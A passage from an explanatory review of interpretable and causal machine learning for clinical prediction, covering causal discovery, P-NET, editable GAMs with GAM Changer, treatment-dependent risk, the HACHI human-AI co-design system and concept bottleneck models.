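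If a doctor objected to an arrow in the causal diagram and the developers redrew it, the explanation would change but every prediction would stay the same. The change can still be an improvement, because an arrow can misstate what causes what in patients and the doctor may know better. Replacing the hour of a blood test with urea in an explanation to please a doctor is not an improvement. Redrawing the arrow also wouldn't fix a model that relies on race in a way the doctor thinks is wrong.

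### Learning the arrows from a model's predictions

The methods above require a person to draw the graph. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, 2020) tried to learn part of it from data. Their graph contains the model's prediction and clinically named findings, such as fluid around the lung. The network's input is only pixels, so the graph is a deliberately rough approximation of how the network works.

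They used an algorithm called FCI, which belongs to a family of methods known as causal discovery. It begins by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes a connection whenever the two variables are statistically independent, either outright or among cases that match on some of the other variables. Finally, it uses the pattern of what remains to add arrowheads. Sani and colleagues imposed one rule in advance, that a prediction can't cause anything in the image. Each finding then ends up in one of four positions:

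- An arrow to the prediction means that the finding is a cause of it.
- An arrow with a circle at its tail means that the finding may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the link.
- A two-headed arrow means that the two share a hidden common cause and the finding has no effect of its own.
- No connection means that the finding is irrelevant once other variables are taken into account.

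Sani and colleagues used a simulation to show that FCI can detect the influence of an unmeasured variable. They generated 5,000 pictures containing bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A network trained on the pictures reached 81% accuracy. When the team ran FCI without the data on circles, its output still showed that rectangles and the network's predictions were linked only through an unmeasured variable.

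It could do this because of the horizontal bars. They made rectangles more common, so if rectangles raised the prediction, horizontal bars should have raised it too. But horizontal bars did not raise the prediction once the algorithm took vertical bars into account.

The clinical experiment used 120 chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 119 from people whose reports listed no findings. The network classified about three-quarters of 50 test images correctly. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 100 resampled versions of the data, using seven findings from the radiologists' reports. FCI repeatedly identified infiltration (hazy shadowing), effusion and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) as causes or possible causes of the prediction, but mostly did not identify the other four findings as such. The team found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia, although they say they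 have no expertise in lung disease.

The choice of images makes the result much weaker. The comparison X-rays had no reported findings, so an effusion in this dataset almost always meant that the image came from the pneumonia group. A network that identified pneumonia patients by something else, such as the type of X-ray machine used for very ill people, would also have made predictions that correlated with effusion. FCI can in principle flag such a hidden cause, but 239 images is a small sample for this, and some of the arrows from the three findings had a circle at the tail, which means that FCI could not rule out a hidden cause. Patients who had effusions without pneumonia would have been a better comparison group.

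Sani and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on the same network. Both highlighted large areas of lung, but a highlighted area can't distinguish effusion from pneumothorax because the two conditions can occupy the same place. A graph of named findings is easier for a doctor to question. Their method, like LIME, needs only the model's outputs.

Still, anyone with access to a model can run an experiment to find out what causes its predictions, so relying on observation alone is odd. Sani and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that researchers tested on the same lesions with and without violet markings. The markings changed how likely the network was to call a lesion cancerous, and the test required no causal discovery. Adding an effusion to an X-ray is harder than adding ink to a photograph of skin. Sani and colleagues hoped in 2020 that image generators would soon make realistic edits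 possible, which would also allow a proper check of their graphs. The COVID-19 audit in the previous section used generated images for much the same purpose.

### Causal models that users revise

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that a correct explanation exists, namely the true causal model of the system, and that researchers have barely tried to find it. They often attribute disagreements between explanation methods to the lack of a known correct explanation. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into questions about the data, how the model works, and why it made a particular decision. He offers proofs that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all of them, and that any other causal model must get at least one wrong.

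Karimi's proof that the true causal model is necessary follows almost directly from a definition and an assumption. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model, and he assumes that his questions can tell any two causal models apart, so a different model will fail on at least one question. He denies that this is a tautology and compares it to the theoretical limit on a classifier's accuracy, which researchers approach without reaching. This is a reasonable way to set a goal, but it gives no guidance on how wrong an approximate graph can be before its explanations do harm.

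Another problem is that Karimi's argument covers two different systems, the disease and the neural network. The causal model of a disease is unknown and may take decades of research to find, whereas a network's causal model is its code and weights, which its owner has in full. The network is hard to explain because it is too large for anyone to follow. Karimi more or less concedes this when he says that tracing a network's internal computations is already a successful form of causal discovery, but that it has to group billions of parts into ideas a person can use. So missing knowledge of the disease is not the main difficulty in explaining what determined a particular output. Explaining what a patient could do to lower her risk requires understanding both the disease and the network.

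Karimi recommends approximate causal models that users revise. A doctor would ask "what if" questions, notice answers that look wrong, and correct the arrows in the causal graph or the choice of variables. Karimi acknowledges that finding the arrows automatically is difficult because hidden common causes can produce false arrows, the data required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and several graphs may fit the same data equally well. He accepts that simple feature scores may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, but considers causal graphs necessary when someone intends to act.

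He himself objects that people may not reason in graphs at all. When someone asks what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently, it is hard to say which variable to change. The same problem arises in medicine, where a doctor might ask what a competent colleague would have done with the same patient.

A more practical worry is that users' revisions could make a graph more plausible without making it more accurate. In the kidney example, reversing one arrow moved 20 of the 40 points from one feature to the other. A doctor who believes that blood pressure is usually the cause would draw that arrow and then see an explanation that confirmed her belief. Karimi suggests sensitivity analysis, in which the graph is changed slightly to check whether the explanation holds. For the kidney patient it would not hold, and a display could then show that the credit depends on an unsettled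 question. Doctors' corrections would be most useful if each one had to come with evidence, such as a trial or a known sequence of events.

Such clinical proposals are still at an early stage. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, set out a framework for predicting lung cancer risk from CT scans and risk factors such as smoking, but present no new algorithm or test results. In their graph, smoking affects the disease, the disease affects the scan, and the scanner affects only the scan. A good explanation should therefore change with smoking but not with the scanner.

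This is a sensible standard for how a model ought to behave, but an existing model's prediction may well depend on the scanner even though the patient's outcome doesn't. The COVID-19 detectors' predictions, for example, depended on where an X-ray came from. In such cases, an explanation based on the ideal graph would leave out this dependence, which is what a doctor most needs to know.

### P-NET, a network wired like a pathway chart

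Unlike Shapley Flow, which draws a graph around an existing model, P-NET uses a graph to build the model. Elmarakeby and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*. P-NET predicts from a prostate tumour's genetic profile whether the cancer is primary (still at its original site) or metastatic (spread to other parts of the body).

*The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a review, describes how P-NET is wired. Each input node is a gene, which connects only to the pathways it belongs to, rather than to every node in the next layer as in an ordinary dense network. A pathway is a group of genes whose products work together on some task in the cell. Pathways connect to the broader biological processes they contribute to, and so on up to the prediction. These connections come from Reactome, a database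 of known pathways. Later researchers tested a version with 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways over six layers, trained on data from 1,013 patients.

Removing most of the connections leaves far fewer weights to learn, which matters when there are nine times as many genes as patients. Elmarakeby and colleagues report that P-NET predicted better than other machine learning models, including dense networks. They also suggest that it could help identify aggressive disease among patients with primary tumours. That would require forecasting which tumours will spread, which is harder than distinguishing tumours that have spread from those that haven't.

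P-NET has fewer connections than a dense network, and those connections are chosen on biological grounds. Having fewer connections can by itself prevent a network from memorising a small dataset, so the comparison with dense networks doesn't show that the biology helped. To separate the two effects, one can assign genes to pathways at random while keeping the number of genes in each pathway the same. If this shuffled network predicts just as well, the pathway names on P-NET's nodes are only labels, and the biology did not improve its accuracy.

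P-NET's wiring guarantees that a node called "DNA repair" receives information only from DNA repair genes, but not that the node measures how well the tumour repairs its DNA. Training sets the node's weights to whatever helps the prediction, so the node could end up detecting little more than one mutated gene. P-NET is more open than an ordinary network, but it isn't inherently interpretable as CURB-65 is.

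Researchers apply DeepLIFT to the trained network to score every hidden node, then rank the nodes to find out which pathways mattered. The ranking is therefore a post-hoc explanation of a partly interpretable model. DeepLIFT did poorly in the benchmark on hospital records. That benchmark used different networks and data, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test the rankings.

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* examined whether concerns about KPNNs, an earlier family of biology-based networks, also applied to P-NET. The researchers first reproduced the original network and its scores by using the same random seeds. This confirmed the calculation but didn't show whether a different seed would give the same ranking, so they then trained the network repeatedly from different starting weights.

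Rankings can change between such runs even if the predictions don't, because many genes belong to several pathways and a network can send the same information through any of them. One run might route a mutation's effect mainly through a cell-division pathway and another mainly through a DNA-damage pathway. A biologist who saw only one ranking would not learn that the other pathway can carry the same effect.

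They also trained networks on artificial control data to measure how much a pathway's ranking depends on the network's connections. Suppose, for example, that ten genes are equally informative in the control data, and that pathway A contains eight of them and pathway B two. A scores 8 and B scores 2, purely because A is larger. If A then scores 12 and B scores 6 on real tumour data, A still ranks first on raw scores. But B is the more interesting result, because its score is three times its control score, while A's is one and a half times.

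The study then corrects P-NET's scores for this kind of bias and reports that the corrected rankings are more specific. Uncorrected rankings probably favour pathways with prominent positions in the database, which may be the ones that scientists have studied most. The network's wiring alone might therefore produce a list topped by famous cancer pathways, which would look convincing to an oncologist.

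*Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, a newer paper from the group behind P-NET, is more favourable, citing an independent reuse of the model as having validated its "usability and robustness". This reuse doesn't settle the question about rankings, since a network can keep its accuracy from one run to the next while its top pathways change. A laboratory that wants to act on a P-NET ranking should retrain the network many times, subtract what the network's wiring produces by itself, and pursue only the pathways that stay near the top.

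Retraining P-NET can help test an oncologist's objection to its pathways. If she thinks a gene belongs in a pathway, the developers can add the connection and retrain, which may change the predictions as well as the explanation. If the new network is less accurate, that is some evidence against her. Reversing a disputed arrow in a Shapley Flow graph leaves the predictions unchanged, so their accuracy can't help settle the dispute.

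## Risk models that clinicians edit or build in rounds

An oncologist who objects to one of P-NET's pathways has to wait for developers to retrain the whole network. Some simpler models let clinicians change only the part they object to. The best-known argument for these simpler models comes from work on risk models for pneumonia patients.

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this pattern was real in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight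 to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana adds in *Transparent ML* (2017) that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had helped lower their death rate.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the asthma pattern by changing one weight. On one of the project's two datasets, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks.

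### Curves that are the model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the other pneumonia dataset with a generalised additive model (GAM). Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, while a GAM gives each feature a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted risk, β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of curve j at the patient's value. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a risk of 50% and about −2.2 for a risk of 10%. A variant called GA²M adds terms for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and shows each as a coloured grid.

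An imaginary asthmatic patient's score starts at the constant, −2.2. His age adds 0.3, his temperature −0.1, the absence of cancer −0.2 and his asthma −0.4. The total is −2.6, and 1/(1 + e^2.6) gives a risk of 6.9%. The prediction involves no other steps, so a doctor who can see the constant and the curves can see the whole model. Each curve's average height over the training patients is zero, so in a GAM without pairs, its height for a given patient is also that feature's interventional Shapley value on the log-odds scale. Running SHAP would therefore give the doctor no new information.

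The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data on nearly 300,000 patients and almost 4,000 features.

| AUC on test patients | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
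| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network probably also predicted lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no rules about these conditions.

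The heart rate curve revealed a different problem. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever coded the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve where it had no training data.

### Rudin's argument and its limits

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She claims that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, as mentioned in the dispute over heat maps, and warns that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested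 again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This confusion can't arise with a GAM, because nobody needs to approximate a GAM to explain it.

Her argument about outside information is especially relevant to medicine. Doctors often know something that the record leaves out, and to combine it with a risk score they have to know what the score already includes. If they can see that a pneumonia model has no term for living alone, they can adjust for it. With an opaque model, they might count it twice or not at all.

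Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, though opaque models are usually defended as more accurate. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features, and the results above mostly support her. She adds that a readable model helps people find faults in their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

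Still, the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by 0.09 on one pneumonia dataset. A GAM might have closed that gap, but Caruana and colleagues report no GAM for those data. Rudin concedes that some fields might need an opaque model, though she had not come across such a field. She also concedes that deep networks have major advantages on images. The accuracy argument for opaque models is therefore weak for blood results and medical histories, but stronger for X-rays.

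The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't examine them all carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, since fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. Sorting works well for explaining a prediction, but experts could still miss a term that is dangerous for a small group, which was the worry in the 1990s.

Even when everyone can read a risk curve, its shape may be hard to explain. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues know exactly what the model computes but can only guess why these jumps occur. They suggest that retirement may change people's activity and insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the later jump could also be an artefact.

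### Editing a curve with GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a free program that lets doctors edit a GAM's curves in a web browser. (The lead author is not the Wang who developed Shapley Flow.) They used it on a GAM for the same pneumonia data. One of the team's physicians objected to the jump in late old age, where the predicted risk of death rose by 4.89% between 86 and 87. An edit to that jump goes as follows:

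1. Load the trained model and a sample of patients. The program displays the curve for the most important feature, which here is age.
2. Draw a box around the part to change, from 81 to 87.
3. Choose a tool. "Interpolate" replaces the selected part with a straight line between its ends. Other tools drag it up or down, level it with a neighbouring value, set it to zero, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible.
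4. Watch the performance panel, which recalculates accuracy, AUC and the counts of right and wrong predictions. It can do this for everyone, for the patients in the box, or for a group such as women.
5. Check who is affected. The program compares the selected patients with all patients on every other feature and puts the biggest differences at the top.
6. Record the reason. Each edit has a time stamp and a message, and anyone can go back to an earlier version. The user has to confirm every edit before saving the new model.

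Suppose the curve is flat at 0.20 from age 81 to 86 and jumps to 0.38 at 87 (these heights are invented). The straight line from 81 to 87 rises by 0.03 a year, so replacing the curve with it raises an 86-year-old's age term from 0.20 to 0.35. If her other terms and the constant add up to −2.2, her predicted risk rises from 11.9% to 13.6%.

The physician also objected to a sudden fall in risk above age 100, which might have led a hospital to deny care to very old patients, so the team levelled the curve there. The change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and made the model wrongly predict death for two more of them, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The program also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, but the doctor still has to decide whether a higher predicted risk would help or harm them.

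For asthma, the team set the term to zero. In the prototype that Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) describe in *GAM CHANGER*, this meant raising it from −0.2. They call the edit conservative because it gives asthmatic patients an average risk, when their true risk without prompt care may well be higher.

### The sepsis edits

Another physician on the team had trained a GAM on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. Its AUC was 0.865, and several of its curves were strange. The model uses breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

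| Feature | Strange pattern | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at about 96°F (35.6°C) | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature | Risk dips at 103–104°F | Levelled |
| Temperature | Several small dips at 104–105.5°F | Made to rise steadily |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Levelled |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 above normal | Made to rise steadily |
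| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 below normal | Levelled at the higher risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk fluctuates from 60 to 80 above normal | Straight line |

The physician smoothed only some parts of the model. One part left alone was a plateau in risk for breathing rates between 8 and 28 above normal, which a straight line would have removed. Such rates are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. The physician also kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressures, although those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might have made different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

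These are careful decisions, but the model was trained to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it. The physician suspected that the dip at 103–104°F came from doctors waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. If so, the dip correctly predicted what doctors did, and levelling it moved the model towards what they should have done. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but their paper does not test whether the edits help patients.

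### What an edit can get wrong

For the imaginary asthmatic patient, setting the asthma term to zero changes the log-odds from −2.6 to −2.2 and the predicted risk from 6.9% to 10.0%. The doctor has changed the model and its explanation together, so the explanation is as faithful as before. By contrast, replacing the hour of a blood test with urea changed only the display and left the predicted risk the same. The new estimate of 10.0% isn't necessarily better than 6.9%.

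The edited model will look less accurate on past data. For every 1,000 similar patients who came to the hospital under the old policy, about 69 died, but the edited model predicts 100 deaths. A correct edit should lower accuracy here, because those patients had care that the new policy might withhold. For an oncologist who wanted to rewire P-NET, a drop in accuracy was some evidence against the change. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care. A doctor choosing the care needs a repaired model. Users can spot an edit that accidentally wrecks the model from the performance panel, but they can't use it to distinguish a sound correction from a mistaken one of the same size.

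Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the model also has a wheezing term of −0.1 because wheezing patients received prompt care too. After the edit, an asthmatic patient who wheezes still gets that −0.1. Retraining the model without asthma could be worse, because wheezing would then partly stand in for asthma. Its term might fall to −0.3, which would also lower the predicted risk of wheezing patients who don't have asthma. Similarly, a network retrained without the hour of a blood test could recover the hour from other features. GAM Changer's comparison of affected patients would probably rank wheezing near the top of its list, but the doctor would have to edit that term herself.

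Experts can also be wrong or disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One said that other features already covered experience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third participant was uncomfortable changing the score without asking a finance expert.

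All seven participants gave the program the top rating for enjoyment, but they already used GAMs at work and had answered an advertisement on a GAM library's website. One worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't prevent biased or malicious edits. A later reviewer can at least check the recorded reasons for the edits.

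### Risk under current care

Editing one term can't fix a problem that van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, find in many clinical prediction models. A model trained on ordinary records without regard to treatment predicts risk under current care, meaning whatever mix of treatments similar patients received at the time. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without the treatment:

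risk under current care = P(death | x)

risk without treatment = P(death | x, do(no treatment))

Here x is the patient's data, and "do" again means changing something in the patient. Suppose that 90% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia go to intensive care, where 5% die, and that the other 10%, who are equally ill, go home, where 24% die. The unedited model predicts the risk under current care, which is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 24% = 6.9%. The doctor needs the risk at home, which is 24%. Her edit raised the prediction to 10.0%, which is in the right direction but less than half that figure. No curve in the model contains the 24%, and the other curves also describe patients who received hospital care.

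Training only on patients who went home would not solve this, because doctors send home the least ill patients. Adding treatment as a feature has the same weakness. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk from New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes the entry to "no medicine", the predicted risk falls to 8%. The medicine is very unlikely to be harming her. People who take it have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model does not include that history.

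QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for statins that people started during the study, so some people may look low-risk because patients like them later took the drug. A review of models for patients on heart-lung bypass machines found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received the treatment, although 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it.

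Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment a predicted risk assumes and to estimate the risk under each option. Randomised trials can supply such estimates directly, but they are often small and exclude many patients. Ordinary records can also work if they include doctors' reasons for giving or withholding the treatment, but many don't. For the pneumonia model, that would mean knowing why doctors sent some asthmatic patients home. Getting these estimates takes much more work than moving a line on a screen, but doctors can't safely use the model to send patients home without them.

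### HACHI, a model built in rounds

GAM Changer starts from a finished model. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, involve clinicians earlier with a system called HACHI. An AI agent, which is a large language model working through a fixed procedure, reads clinical notes and looks for yes/no questions that predict an outcome. The finished model is a logistic regression on a handful of answers:

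ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁c₁ + … + βₖcₖ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer to question j is yes and 0 if it is no. Each question is a concept, a finding with a clinical name. (The next section covers models that use concepts for images.) In each round, the agent does the following:

1. Read every note and list short keyphrases, such as "neck pain".
2. Find the keyphrases that best predict the outcome, and turn them into k starting questions.
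3. Answer each question for each note, and fit the weights.
4. Take out one question, find keyphrases that predict what the remaining questions miss, and propose replacements.
5. Fit a model with each replacement and compare AUCs on patients held back from training. Keep the best replacement if it beats the old question.
6. Move on to the next question and repeat.

Feng and colleagues ran ten iterations of the replacement steps. Clinicians and data scientists then spent one or two hours reviewing the questions, the agent's answers and the patients it got wrong. They changed the agent's instructions, the choice of patients or the code, then started another round.

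### Brain injury in children

Their first model was for children who come to an emergency department after a head injury. A CT scan can show a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. The team began with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who did not, from two hospital campuses in Oakland and Mission Bay, and asked for five questions.

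| Round | AUC | Fault the team found | Change for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn from the scan. Another asked whether the note mentioned a coma score. | Remove children who already had a diagnosis or scan result. Ask only about the patient, not the note. |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk. | Accept a question only if its weight has the expected sign. |
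| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay. | Give the campuses equal weight. |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUC at Mission Bay rose to 0.80 and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. | None |

The first model had the highest AUC but was the least usable. Many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes, so the agent was partly finding that diagnosis rather than predicting it. An automated search for the best AUC would have kept this model. The clinicians could see the problem and reject the model because it had only five questions, one of which was about "brain bleed".

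The change after round 2 is more doubtful. The language model, not the clinicians, supplied the expected signs, and the rule excluded any question whose weight had a different sign. In the pneumonia project, an unexpected sign for asthma alerted the researchers to the effect of treatment. If they had used this rule, the agent would have replaced asthma with a more plausible question, and they would not have learned that the data were unsuitable for deciding admissions. A safer rule would flag the unexpected sign and require someone to investigate it before the agent continues.

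The final weights are 1.58 for loss of consciousness, 0.73 for altered mental status, 0.25 for headache, 0.08 for head trauma and −0.22 for a normal gait. A child who lost consciousness and has an altered mental status therefore has about ten times the odds of a child with neither, if their other answers match (e^2.31 ≈ 10). The head trauma question barely changes the prediction, since the answer was yes for 95% of the children. The model can rank patients, but someone would have to adjust its constant before a doctor could read its output as a probability, because the team deliberately chose a large share of injured children.

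Feng and colleagues compared HACHI with PECARN, the most widely used rule for these children, and with a model built from a single list of suggested risk factors. The list combined factors that PECARN's developers had considered with suggestions from OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians. The AUC was 0.91 for HACHI, 0.88 for the list-based model, and 0.75 for PECARN. With each model set to detect about 90% of the injuries, HACHI correctly ruled out injury in 81% of uninjured children (interval 55% to 88%), compared with 64% for the list-based model and 56% for PECARN, which detected 94% of the injuries.

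This comparison favours HACHI. The team fitted its weights to data from the hospitals where they tested it, whereas PECARN was a fixed rule developed elsewhere. PECARN was also designed to miss very few injuries, and a rule that misses one brain injury in ten would be hard to defend in an emergency department. The list is a fairer comparison, and it scored within 0.03 of HACHI. The review page also showed the team how each round's model performed on held-out patients, so the later changes may partly fit those particular children.

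### Kidney injury after surgery

Feng and colleagues had a cleaner test for the kidney model. They used notes that anaesthetists wrote before general surgery to predict kidney injury in the following week. The data covered 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not. After three rounds, they tested the models on patients from a later period, April to December 2024.

| AUC | Original period | Later period |
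|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal model (an existing risk score) | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| List of 30 factors from OpenEvidence | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The big improvement came after round 1, when the clinicians noticed that the agent had considered only the patients and not the type of surgery. The default instructions had limited the agent to patients, so part of the improvement came from correcting those instructions. After round 2, the clinicians objected that questions such as whether the surgery was "high-risk" were too vague for two doctors to answer the same way. The agent then had to add examples, such as an expected blood loss above 500 mL. Feng and colleagues credit this precision with raising the AUC to 0.73, but on the later patients the AUC fell slightly. The clearer questions are still useful if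 doctors are going to answer them.

Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors could answer the questions themselves, without a language model. This would change the inputs, because the agent recorded whether a note mentioned something. A child whose gait nobody had checked and a child who could not walk both counted as "no" for a normal gait, but a doctor at the bedside would distinguish between them. All the patients came from one academic medical centre, and Feng and colleagues say the models need testing on new patients in real time before anyone relies on them.

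The kidney model also has the problem that van Geloven and colleagues describe. One of its ten questions is whether the surgery is minimally invasive, and a yes has a weight of −0.74, which roughly halves the predicted odds of kidney injury. Surgeons may already choose open surgery for their sickest patients, in which case the weight would partly reflect who had each operation rather than what the operation did to their kidneys. A surgeon could still take the weight as a reason to choose minimally invasive surgery.

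## Correcting image models through concepts and marked regions

A concept bottleneck model does for images roughly what HACHI does for clinical notes. One network estimates a list of named findings from the image, and a second, smaller network computes the answer from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) because it lets a doctor overwrite a finding and see how the answer changes.

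Their medical task was to grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, with 36,369 examples. The grade runs from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also scored ten findings, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. For an X-ray x,

predicted findings ĉ = g(x)

predicted grade ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues trained the two networks, g and f, in three ways:

- Independent: g learns to predict the findings, and f separately learns to compute the grade from the radiologists' own scores.
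- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint: both learn at once, minimising the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the findings.

The typical error (root mean square) was 0.435 grade points with independent training and 0.418 with the other two methods. An ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the X-ray had an error of 0.441, so using the findings did not reduce accuracy here.

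### Overwriting a finding

Suppose an imaginary model has three findings, each scored from 0 to 3, and its second step is

grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.3 × spurs + 0.1 × calcification

For one knee, the first network scores narrowing 1, spurs 3 and calcification 0, so the grade is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.6. The radiologist sees that the "spur" is an artefact on the film and changes the 3 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.7. If the right grade is 1, the error has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.3.

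Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted findings with the radiologists' recorded scores. Correcting two findings cut the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained model did best because its second network had been trained on true findings.

Two corrections produced a large gain, but no clinician took part, and a clinician would sometimes enter a wrong value. Knee grading is also a particularly favourable task, since radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade. The second task was to identify bird species from 112 features such as wing colour. The independent and sequential models got 24% of photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

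Overwriting a finding changes the model's prediction, unlike editing the text of an explanation, but only for that patient. Both networks stay the same, so the next knee image with the same artefact will produce the same false spur, and someone will have to correct it again.

The list of findings is a faithful account of the second step, because f receives nothing else. It doesn't explain why the first network scored the spur as a 3. That network is as opaque as any other image network and could be using a shortcut. Koh and colleagues tested for shortcuts by training models on photographs in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then shuffling the backgrounds. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the shuffled photographs, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so the background is a poor guide to that colour. Bottleneck models would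 lack this protection if a finding always came from the same X-ray machine.

### Leakage

All of this assumes that the score for "bone spur" carries information only about bone spurs. Researchers call any extra information leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using findings such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of those findings. In training, the model can learn to store that information in the score for grade.

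Here is how that could work, with invented scores:

| Tumour | Has it spread? | Score for "high grade" |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade | No | 0.1 |
| Low grade | Yes | 0.3 |
| High grade | No | 0.7 |
| High grade | Yes | 0.9 |

Any score above 0.5 counts as high grade, so all four scores are correct and checking the findings would reveal no error. But the second network has learned to recommend whole-body treatment at 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose the first network wrongly gives 0.1 to a high-grade tumour that has not spread, and the pathologist correctly changes the score to 1. The closest score the second network has learned from is 0.9, so it wrongly recommends whole-body treatment, as if the cancer had spread, and the pathologist can't see why.

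The removal test from the opening section wouldn't detect that the score's name is misleading. The recommendation depends on the score's value, so removing the score would change the recommendation a lot, and the score would pass as a faithful explanation.

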